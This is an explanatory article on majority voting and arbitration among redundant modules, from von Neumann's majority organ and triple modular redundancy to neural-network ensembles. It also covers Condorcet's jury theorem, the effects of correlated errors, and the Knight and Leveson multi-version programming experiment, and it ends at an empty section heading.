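# Voting and arbitration between redundant neural sub-networks

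## What does it mean for redundant modules to vote?

Modules in a system are redundant when they all perform the same task and any one of them could do it alone. This lets the system compare their outputs before it uses one. A module can be a circuit, a whole computer, a program, a trained network or a sub-network inside a larger one. Engineers have used this arrangement since the 1950s to build reliable computers from unreliable parts, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since about 1990.

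A car might read speed limit signs with two image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Both receive the same camera image. If both output 20, the car accepts a limit of 20. If one outputs 20 and the other 70, the car passes the image to a third classifier and uses its answer. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) reported in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* that networks frequently misread a 20 sign as a 70 sign.

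The third classifier here is an arbiter, a further module or a person that the system consults only on disputed inputs, those on which the first modules disagree. A voter is simpler. It is a fixed rule or circuit that compares the outputs of all the modules and passes on the majority answer, the one that more than half of them gave. Some voters accept a plurality, the largest share of the votes even if it is below half. An arbiter that is only another classifier of the same kind adds little. Once two modules out of three agree, the third vote cannot change the result, so calling the third module only for disputes saves computing and otherwise reproduces a majority vote. An arbiter can add more when it has something the first two lack, such as more time, a second camera or training on disputed inputs.

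Neither device helps if both classifiers output 70, because there is no disagreement to resolve and the car accepts the wrong limit. If the two misreadings share a cause, such as glare across the first digit, they are a common-mode failure, in which several modules fail on the same input for the same reason.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

People compared separate calculations to find errors before electronic computers existed. Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that in 1821 Charles Babbage and John Herschel were checking astronomical tables that two human computers had calculated separately. If two such tables differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Two modules can therefore detect an error but not correct it, which is why sailors were once advised to take one chronometer or three, but never two.

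The advice against pairs is too strict. Detecting a disagreement is enough wherever the system can respond safely without resolving it. A machine can switch itself off, a car can slow down, and a screening programme can refer the case to a doctor. A ship in mid-ocean has no such option because it still needs to know the time.

A third module makes correction possible, because the two that agree outvote the one that differs. If each output is a single bit, three modules always produce a majority. But a sign classifier chooses among dozens of classes, so three of them can give three different answers. Gao and colleagues therefore had to add a rule to use one designated network's answer in that case.

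Correction also depends on the majority being right. Two people working separately for the Astronomical Society in London once computed the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei. A third person examined the catalogue and missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily, who suspected an error on other grounds, got the same wrong result when he first recomputed the position. A vote among the three calculations would have accepted it unanimously.

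### Von Neumann's majority organ

John von Neumann asked how a machine could give dependable results when every part in it sometimes fails, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, published in 1956). His building block was the majority organ, a component with three inputs and one output, each either on or off. The output takes the state that at least two of the inputs share. His method was to feed the same information into several identical machines and take the majority result as true.

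Von Neumann allowed for failure of the majority organ too. Suppose it malfunctions with probability ε, so that its output is the opposite of what it should be, and suppose each input line is wrong with probability η, independently of the other two. At least two inputs are then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong when a working organ receives a wrong majority, or when a faulty organ inverts a correct one:

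error of the output = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each input is wrong 10% of the time and the organ fails 1% of the time, the output is wrong only 3.7% of the time. If the organ fails 20% of the time, the output is wrong 22% of the time, which is worse than any single input.

Repeated voting preserves the signal only if ε, the probability that a voting organ fails, is below 1/6. A vote helps most in proportion when its inputs are only slightly better than a coin toss. In that case, a perfect vote of three multiplies their small advantage over one half by 3/2, and the organ's noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The product of these two factors is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or higher, every further round of voting weakens the signal until it has no relation to the right answer, which von Neumann called "total irrelevance". If ε is lower, repeated voting holds the error slightly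 above ε, at about 10% for organs that fail 8% of the time. The error cannot fall below ε because nothing corrects the last organ.

His full construction needed a much stricter limit, ε below 0.0073, because some organs in a real circuit receive three different signals instead of three copies of one. It also roughly tripled the number of parts with every added layer, and he judged it impractical. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) credits Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds at most one other gate. Formulas built from noisy three-input gates can compute every logical function reliably when ε is below 1/6, but not when it is 1/6 or higher.

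All of this assumes that malfunctions occur independently. Von Neumann said it would be "a good deal more realistic" to assume some dependence between them, but he used the simpler assumption in that work.

### Triple modular redundancy

Ten years later Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out what voting could do for space and military computers that nobody could repair in operation. In triple modular redundancy, or TMR, three identical units receive the same input and send their outputs to a majority voter. Let r be the reliability of one unit, the probability that it does not fail during the mission. Assume for the moment that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The trio works if all three units work, which has probability r³. It also works if exactly one fails, which has probability 3r²(1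 − r), since any of the three may be the one. Together:

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

Three units with reliability r = 0.9 make a trio with reliability R = 0.972. At r = 0.99, voting cuts the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000, a much larger proportional reduction. Voting changes reliability by R − r = r(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is negative when r is between 0 and 0.5, so if units fail more often than they work, the majority fails even more often. For example, three units with r = 0.4 make a trio with R = 0.352.

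This matters for long missions. A computer that runs for its mean time to failure, with a constant failure rate, has a reliability of 1/e, or about 0.37. Tripling the whole machine lowers that to 0.31. Lyons and Vanderkulk's remedy was to split the computer into many small modules, triple each one, and vote after each. If the computer is split into m equal modules, each has a reliability of 0.37 to the power 1/m, which is close to 1 when m is large. At that reliability, tripling a module greatly reduces its chance of failure. The whole machine works only if every trio does, so its reliability is that of one trio to the power m. With perfect voters, using 60 tripled modules raises the computer's reliability from 0.37 to 0.95.

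Voters can fail too, and if three units feed a single voter, one fault in that voter defeats all the redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore tripled the voters as well, one for each copy of the next module, so that a broken voter spoils only one copy out of three. With voters of reliability 0.999 instead of perfect ones, the computer must be split into about 67 modules rather than 60 to reach a reliability of 0.95, and it becomes 3.20 times its original size. Splitting it further raises reliability to a maximum of 0.988 at 1,000 modules, when each module is no bigger than the voting circuitry in front of it and the computer needs roughly six times the original equipment. Beyond that, the voters add more faults than they remove, and reliability eventually falls towards zero.

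A voter that compares bits can be small and nearly perfect, but a trained network acting as arbiter is larger and makes more errors, so any calculation of the system's reliability should include the arbiter's errors from the start.

### Separately written programs and separately trained networks

TMR protects against broken parts but not against design mistakes, because three copies of a faulty program produce the same wrong output and the voter passes it on. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis, computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming to address this. Several programmers or teams independently write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and votes on their outputs. The voter is harder to design than in hardware, since two correct programs can differ in the last decimal place and a strict comparison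 would treat them as disagreeing. Chen and Avizienis hoped that people working separately would make different mistakes. A mistake in the specification still reaches every version, and experiments had to test whether the remaining mistakes cause failures on different inputs.

Hansen and Salamon (1990), in *Neural Network Ensembles*, applied the idea to neural networks and listed "fault tolerant computing" among the paper's keywords. They chose the architecture and settings by cross-validation, which means testing a network on data held back from its training. They then reduced the remaining error on new inputs with an ensemble, a set of trained models whose outputs the system combines into one. Because training starts from random weights, repeated runs on the same data produce networks that make somewhat different errors. Producing another version requires another training run rather than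 another team of programmers.

### What changes when the modules are learned

Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula assumes that a module gives the right output unless it has broken. A neural network without a fault still misreads some inputs, so r has to mean the probability that the network is right on a given input. This probability varies with the input, since a dirty sign is harder to read than a clean one for all the networks at once. Identical copies of a network have the same weights and make the same misreadings, so copying a network protects only against faults in the hardware that runs it.

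Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested redundancy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They first gave a trained network the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They therefore skipped the experiment with two identical networks, which could have shown only random hardware errors, such as a stray particle flipping a bit. Catching even these errors takes some engineering. Doran, Ielpo and colleagues (2021), in *Dependable Neural Networks Through Redundancy, A Comparison of Redundant Architectures*, argued that two similar networks on separate hardware may not finish at the same moment, so the designer has to synchronise them before comparing their outputs.

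Doran and Reif then paired different networks. Some were fully connected, with every unit in one layer linked to every unit in the next, and others were convolutional, with small filters that scan the image. Networks of the same type differed in how many bits they used for weights and internal signals. If both networks in a pair gave the same digit, the system accepted it. Otherwise, it returned "undecided". The table shows three of the pairs, with the published percentages converted to numbers of test images.

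| Pair | Both right | Same wrong answer | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 9,815 | 112 | 73 |
| One fully connected, one convolutional | 9,823 | 19 | 158 |
| Two convolutional networks | 9,933 | 21 | 46 |

The two fully connected networks are nearly copies of each other. The better one misreads 151 images, and its partner gives the same wrong digit on 112 of them, so the comparison catches only about a quarter of its errors. In the mixed pair, the convolutional network misreads 42 images, and the comparison misses 19 of these errors. That is less than half, but still far more than if the errors were independent, in which case both networks would be wrong together on fewer than one of the 10,000 images.

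The percentages also imply that, of the 158 images on which the mixed pair disagrees, only the convolutional network is right on 135, only the fully connected one is right on 17, and neither is right on 6. Always following the convolutional network leaves its original 42 errors. A perfect arbiter that had to choose between the two answers would reduce these to 25, consisting of the 6 images on which both answers are wrong and 19 that it would never receive because both networks give the same wrong answer. MNIST is an easy task and these counts are small, but the same accounting applies to any pair of modules. An arbiter can correct errors only where the first modules disagree, so the errors on which they agree remain in the final result.

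### Averaging and gating

Two other ways of using several networks are often given the same names as voting. Gao and colleagues distinguish hard voting, which counts the class that each network chose, from soft voting, which adds up the probabilities that the networks assign to each class and picks the class with the highest total. Soft voting is equivalent to averaging the probabilities, and it can overrule a majority. Suppose two networks give the sign a probability of 0.55 of being a 20 and 0.45 of being a 70, while a third gives 0.05 and 0.95. Hard voting picks 20 by two to one, but soft voting picks 70, with a total of 1.85 against 1.15. Overruling the majority is an advantage if the third network's confidence is justified, but Gao and colleagues caution that such probabilities often do not match how frequently a network is right.

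Averaging also discards the disagreements between networks, which can warn that an answer is doubtful. Doran and Reif added the outputs of the two convolutional networks in the table and got 9,963 images right, more than either network alone (9,958 and 9,951). Nothing marked the other 37 answers as doubtful. Under the agreement rule, the same pair let through only 21 wrong answers and flagged 46 images for a further look. Adding the outputs is the better choice if every image must have an answer and nobody is available to check, but a system with an arbiter needs the disagreements.

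A mixture of experts is further from voting, although Ludmila Kuncheva, a specialist in combining classifiers, lists it among the names used for the whole field. It has several sub-networks, called experts, and a gate, another network that reads the input and chooses which expert answers or how much weight each answer gets. Training encourages the experts to specialise, so they are not redundant in the sense of being interchangeable. Many large language models contain such gates, which save computation by routing each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks. A gate chooses before any expert has answered, whereas an arbiter acts after two answers differ. If a gate sends the picture of the 20 sign to a single expert and that expert outputs 70, there is no second reading to compare it with.

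## How much does agreement prove?

Two modules that agree may both be right, or they may have made the same mistake. Bayes' rule turns the frequencies of these two outcomes into the probability that an agreed answer is right.

### Two independent modules

Suppose that each of two modules is right on 90% of inputs, that their errors are independent, and that only two answers are possible, such as "stop sign" and "no stop sign". The probability that the first module is right, once the second has agreed with it, is:

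P(right | agree) = P(right) × P(agree | right) / P(agree)

The first module is right with probability 0.9, and when it is, the second agrees with probability 0.9, so both are right with probability 0.81. The modules also agree when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They therefore agree on 82% of inputs, and an agreed answer is right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%.

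With more possible answers, two mistaken modules may contradict each other. Let p be the accuracy of each module and q = 1 − p its error rate. If there are k answers and each module's errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong ones, two wrong modules coincide only once in k − 1 times:

P(right | agree) = p² / (p² + q²/(k − 1))

With ten possible answers, this comes to about 99.9%. But real errors cluster on particular wrong answers. For example, networks often misread a 20 sign as a 70. If every error on a given input goes to the same wrong answer, ten possible answers offer no more protection than two.

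These percentages are averages over all agreed answers, and agreement on a rare answer proves much less. Suppose two screening modules each classify 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people correctly, with independent errors, and 100 people out of 10,000 are sick. Both modules flag 81 of the sick people and 99 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so an agreed positive is right in only 81 cases out of 180, or 45%. An agreed negative is wrong once in 8,020 cases. The average over both is still 98.8%, so a designer who looked only at the average would greatly overestimate how reliable agreed positives are.

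### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose 5% of images contain glare that makes both modules give the same wrong answer. To keep its overall accuracy at 0.9, each module must be right on 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, of the remaining images. Errors on those images are still independent. The table compares the two situations when there are two possible answers.

| | Independent errors | Glare on 5% of inputs |
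|---|---|---|
| Both modules right | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Both modules wrong | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Modules agree | 82.0% | 90.5% |
| Agreed answer is right | 98.8% | 94.2% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The modules agree more often than before, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. An engineer who monitored only the rate of agreement would conclude that the system had improved. Having ten possible answers now raises the reliability of an agreed answer only from 94.2% to 94.4%, because glare pushes both modules to the same wrong answer however many others there are.

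The last row adds a third module that the glare affects in the same way. With independent errors, the TMR formula gives a majority error of 2.8%. With glare, the majority is wrong on all of the 5% of images with glare, and on another 0.8% that are clear but that two or more modules happen to get wrong. Adding more modules can remove the 0.8% but not the 5%.

In larger panels, unanimity can be weaker evidence than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that a unanimous panel of N independent modules is right, when there are two possible answers, as 1/(1 + (q/p)^N), where p is each module's accuracy and q is 1 − p. If ten independent modules of accuracy 0.9 all agree, the chance that they are wrong is below one in a billion. In the glare example, ten modules are unanimously right on 55% of inputs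 and unanimously wrong on 5%, so a unanimous answer is right only 91.7% of the time, less often than with two modules. This is because ten modules often disagree on a clear image, where each makes occasional errors of its own, but always agree on an image with glare. Among three modules, a two-to-one vote is even slightly better evidence than a unanimous one (94.7% against 94.2%), because glare never produces a split.

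Real modules can fall just as far short of the independent case. The two fully connected networks in Doran and Reif's digit experiment gave the same answer on 9,927 images, and about 1 in 89 of those answers was wrong. If their errors had been independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong digits, fewer than 1 in 30,000 would have been wrong. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "confabulation consensus" for several language models reaching the same wrong answer by the same faulty reasoning. They attribute it partly to overlapping training data.

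### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for adding more votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 study of majority decisions. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) lists the four assumptions of his jury theorem: the jury chooses between two answers by simple majority, each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, all jurors are equally accurate, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the majority in a jury of three or any larger odd number is more likely to be right than a single juror, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three jurors and 73.3% with nine. If each juror is right 90% of the time, the figures are 97.2% and 99.9%.

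Adding two jurors to an odd-sized jury can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote. All the earlier votes but one then cancel out, and the remaining juror is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. The new jurors correct a wrong majority if that juror is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability qp². They overturn a right majority with probability pq². Since qp² is larger than pq² whenever p is above one half, each added pair then improves the jury, while if p is below one half, each pair makes it worse. When p is above one half, a growing jury approaches certainty because, by the law of large numbers, the share of jurors who are right settles close to p.

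When modules differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best module alone. For example, if one module has accuracy 0.95, two have accuracy 0.8, and all three are independent, the weaker two wrongly outvote the best one on 3.8% of inputs and correct it on only 3.2%. The majority is therefore right 94.4% of the time. Machida, in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained different models on handwritten digits and Belgian traffic signs, and likewise concluded that a majority of three does not always beat the best of them. Whether it does depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

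Independence is harder to secure. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never influence one another can still have correlated votes, because they hear the same witnesses, share the same concepts or sit in the same hot room. If one juror is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Training two networks on separate machines keeps them from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent if they learn from the same images.

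One possible repair is to apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances. Among images with the same amount of glare, the modules' errors may well be independent. But if the glare is bad enough, each module is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding more modules makes the majority vote less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible.

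Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose that modules are right with probability 0.95 on half of the inputs and 0.45 on the other half, and that their errors are independent within each half. A single module is right 70% of the time. A majority vote among very many modules is almost always right on the easy half and almost always wrong on the hard half, so its accuracy is close to 50%. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem, in which large groups remain fallible but do better than small ones. Such results require accuracy to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example fails this condition because accuracy is 0.45 on half of the inputs and never 0.55.

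### Why extra votes stop helping

Error correlation measures how far one module's being wrong goes with another's. For two modules of equal accuracy it is

ρ = (P(both wrong) − q²) / (pq)

The correlation ρ between the modules' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the modules always fail together. In the glare example, both modules are wrong on 5.3% of inputs, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent, which makes ρ about 0.47.

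Now take N modules and count the share of them that are right on an input. This share averages p, but it varies from input to input. Each module contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of modules contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, then dividing by N², gives:

variance of the share = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the share settles at p. If ρ is positive and stays the same as N grows, the variance never falls below ρp(1 − p), because adding modules averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share.

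The formula also gives the number of independent votes that would have the same variance, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). This number stays below 1/ρ however many modules there are. With ρ at 0.47, three modules are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and adding more modules cannot raise that above about 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine language models judging the same items, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

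A variance does not by itself say how often the majority is wrong. For that, one has to assume something about how the errors arise. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assumed that each model has a hidden score on every input and errs when the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models and reflects how hard the input is, and the rest is random noise specific to one model. With enough models the noise averages out, but the majority is still wrong on every input so hard that a typical model errs more than half of the time. If all the models have accuracy p and every two hidden scores have correlation r, the error approaches

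Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) / √r)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models of accuracy 0.9 and r = 0.5, the limit is 3.5%. (The correlation between hidden scores is not the same number as the error correlation ρ.) Turkmen and colleagues proved that this limit holds for the best possible rule for combining the answers, so replacing the majority vote with a cleverer formula would not lower it.

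The limit exists because each added model is as strongly correlated with the others as the earlier ones were. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) showed that a large group with a suitable voting rule can still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between its members becomes small as the group grows. To meet that condition, a panel of modules would need new members that correlate only weakly with most of the existing ones, so adding more networks trained on the same data would not be enough.

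### The best and worst majorities

The accuracy of each module and the correlation of each pair do not determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Three modules can be right or wrong in eight combinations, and a full description needs the probability of each. Kaniovski counts seven equations for these eight unknowns, with three from the accuracies, three from the correlations and one from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. This leaves one unknown free, and the majority's accuracy can depend on it.

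Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003) showed in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* that if three modules are each right 60% of the time, their majority can be right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time. They named the two extremes the pattern of failure and the pattern of success. The table shows both on ten inputs, with each row's inputs divided equally among the modules. In the success column, for instance, each pair of modules is right together on three of the nine inputs, so every module is right on six.

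| Inputs out of ten | Pattern of success | Pattern of failure | Same pairs as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three modules right | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Exactly two right | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Exactly one right | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| None right | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Majority right** | **9** | **4** | **8** |

The three modules have 18 right votes between them in every column, and a majority needs two. In the pattern of success, nine inputs get exactly two right votes each, which uses all 18. In the pattern of failure, four inputs get three right votes each, and six get only one, which the other two modules outvote. The same reasoning gives the limits for any module accuracy p above one third. The majority's accuracy is at most 3p/2 (or 100%, if p is two thirds or more) and at least (3p − 1)/2. If each module's accuracy is 0.9, the majority's is between 85% and 100%.

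The last column is one of 28 arrangements that Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues list in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?* for three modules that are each right on six of ten inputs. In both this arrangement and the pattern of failure, any two modules are both right on four inputs, both wrong on two, and divided on four. Yet the majority is right on eight inputs in the last column and on four in the pattern of failure. No measure that compares modules two at a time could distinguish these arrangements, so an engineer has to count how often all three modules are right or wrong together.

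Of the 28 arrangements, 12 beat the 64.8% that independent modules would achieve, 11 match a single module's accuracy and 5 fall below it. These counts are not probabilities, and Kuncheva and colleagues say they do not know which arrangements real classifiers are most likely to produce. Negative correlation, where one module tends to be right when another is wrong, generally makes the majority more accurate. Positive correlation usually makes it less accurate, but Sasahara and colleagues give an exception with three modules of accuracy 0.7 and an error correlation of about 0.52. All three are right on 50% of the inputs, exactly two on 30% and none on 20%, so the majority is right on 80%, compared with 78.4% for independent modules.

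### Disagreement in large panels

Modules that satisfy every one of Condorcet's assumptions still disagree, and they do so more often as the panel grows. Sasahara and colleagues compared how quickly the majority becomes reliable with how quickly disagreement becomes common. They defined visible dissent as a split with at least two votes on each side, since a lone dissenter may simply be one module's error. For four or more modules with two possible answers, its probability is:

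P(visible dissent) = 1 − p^(N−1)(Nq + p) − q^(N−1)(Np + q)

The formula calculates the chance of visible dissent by subtracting from 1 the chance that at most one module is wrong and the chance that at most one is right. With 20 modules of accuracy 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet there is visible dissent on about 61% of inputs.

As the number of modules N grows, the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like p^N, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(pq))^N, where p is each module's accuracy and q = 1 − p. The two shrink at the same rate when p = 4q, which is an accuracy of 0.8. Below 0.8, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks faster than the chance of a wrong majority, so visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. If a coin toss settles ties, this first happens with 6 modules at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at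 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. It never happens at an accuracy of 0.8 or more.

Disagreement alone is not a sign that the vote has failed. The vote still works at the point where the probability of visible dissent crosses that of a correct majority. With 14 modules of accuracy 0.7, visible dissent has a probability of 95.3% and a correct majority 93.8%, and both occur together on 89% of inputs.

A larger lead is stronger evidence that the majority is right. If the modules are independent and equally accurate, the odds that the majority is right are (p/q) raised to the power of its lead, where p is the chance that a module is right and q is the chance that it is wrong. An 8–6 vote among those 14 modules is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for a majority before anyone sees the votes. A two-to-one vote has a lead of one, so it is only as reliable as a single module's answer, which limits how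 much a tie-breaker of the same kind can add.

Too little disagreement can be a sign of shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 modules of accuracy 0.7, with hidden scores like those of Turkmen and colleagues, correlated at 0.5. Disagreement fell from 95% of inputs to 63%, and all 14 modules were wrong together about once in 66 inputs, compared with once in twenty million for independent modules. Easy inputs and unequal accuracies can also reduce disagreement, so an engineer has to account for both before blaming a shared cause.

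## Do separately built programs and devices fail separately?

In the 1980s, computer scientists tested whether the separately written programs in N-version programming fail on different inputs. Some of the clearest evidence on whether devices such as aircraft sensors fail separately comes from accidents.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students to each write a program from the same specification. Nine studied at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program is part of a simple anti-missile system. It reads simulated radar echoes as points in a plane, tests 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the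 students wrote in Pascal and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases. Each run produced 241 true-or-false results, and a single wrong result counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of service.

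The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

The failure counts of the individual programs show how many joint failures to expect by chance. If programs i and j fail independently, with failure rates pᵢ and pⱼ, they fail together with probability pᵢpⱼ. Adding this up over all 351 pairs gives:

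sum of pᵢpⱼ over all pairs = ((Σp)² − Σp²) / 2

The 27 failure rates add up to 0.01896 and their squares to 0.000104, so the result is about 0.000128, or 128 joint failures in a million inputs. This is slightly too high, because it counts an input on which three programs fail as three pairs. The corrected figure is roughly 126, about a tenth of the observed 1,255. The difference is about 100 times the standard deviation that independence would produce (the published value is z = 100.51). A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

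Joint failures of three or more programs exceeded the prediction by even more. If the programs had failed independently, three or more should have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs. They did so on 704, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures either. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

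Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. The program must decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and one way is to measure the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with the other two points in the same direction, or 180 degrees, with them on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One affected program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, since the rest of their calculations differed, but the first failed every time the second did.

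Programs that share a mistake can still rarely fail together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but rounding makes them differ in borderline cases. This mistake made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

### Objections to the experiment

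Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph published criticisms that the student programmers' process was casual, the testing was inadequate, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

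Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a voter compares outputs and two different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They found no sign in the UCLA publications that anyone had tested for independence. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's short specification did. On program quality, they reported that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which Kelly took part, used methods close to those of the UCLA group and also rejected independence.

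Joseph questioned what counts as a failure. If most of the programs fail but give different wrong outputs, the voter finds no majority, so the system gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has also failed. Who is right depends on the application. The Airbus A310 runs two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnects the system if they disagree, because the aircraft can land safely without it. For a system like that, 1,255 may overstate the number of dangerous inputs. But if an interceptor must launch in time, giving no answer is also dangerous.

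Neither side had compared a casual and a rigorous process on the same problem, so the critics' main claim remained untested. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the programs for this one problem did not fail independently, and that any reliability estimate assuming they did would be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

### Why isolated programmers fail together

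David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a theory in 1985 that explains joint failures without any contact between the programmers, and even without identical mistakes. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if one picks the program at random from all those that programmers might write for the specification. This measures how difficult the input is. If one picks two programs separately, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, with E for the average and Var for the variance, gives:

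P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the input's difficulty, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The actual probability is higher by the variance of θ, which is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Uneven difficulty alone therefore makes programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

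Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 0.1², or 0.01%, which is 100 times the rate under independence. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%. A majority vote among three programs fails on 0.028% of inputs. Voting therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of 3.6, compared with more than 300 if the programs failed independently.

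The 1986 data fit this theory. Two programs picked at random from the 27 failed together on about 13 inputs per million, while the square of the average failure rate is only about 0.5 per million. The variance term therefore accounts for nearly all of the joint failures. The theory does not explain why some inputs are harder. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are inherently difficult, and that compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

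As in Condorcet's jury theorem, a large enough panel outvotes its failing members if θ(x) is below one half on every input. This condition seems to have held in the 1986 experiment. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on any of the one million inputs, so a vote among all 27 would have been right every time. But few projects could pay for 27 programs, and in a panel of three, two programs failing together are enough to defeat the vote.

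### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same pool. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that developers write by two different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for method B too, but none of them are hard for method A. The two programs then never fail together, while independent programs with the same failure rates would fail together once in a million inputs.

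Mixing methods can help even if the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative, the product θ_Aθ_B is never more than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average for two unmixed pairs, one built by each method. If both methods are equally good, mixing them does not reduce reliability.

The difficulty is finding methods whose hard inputs differ. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent those failures.

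### Does voting still pay?

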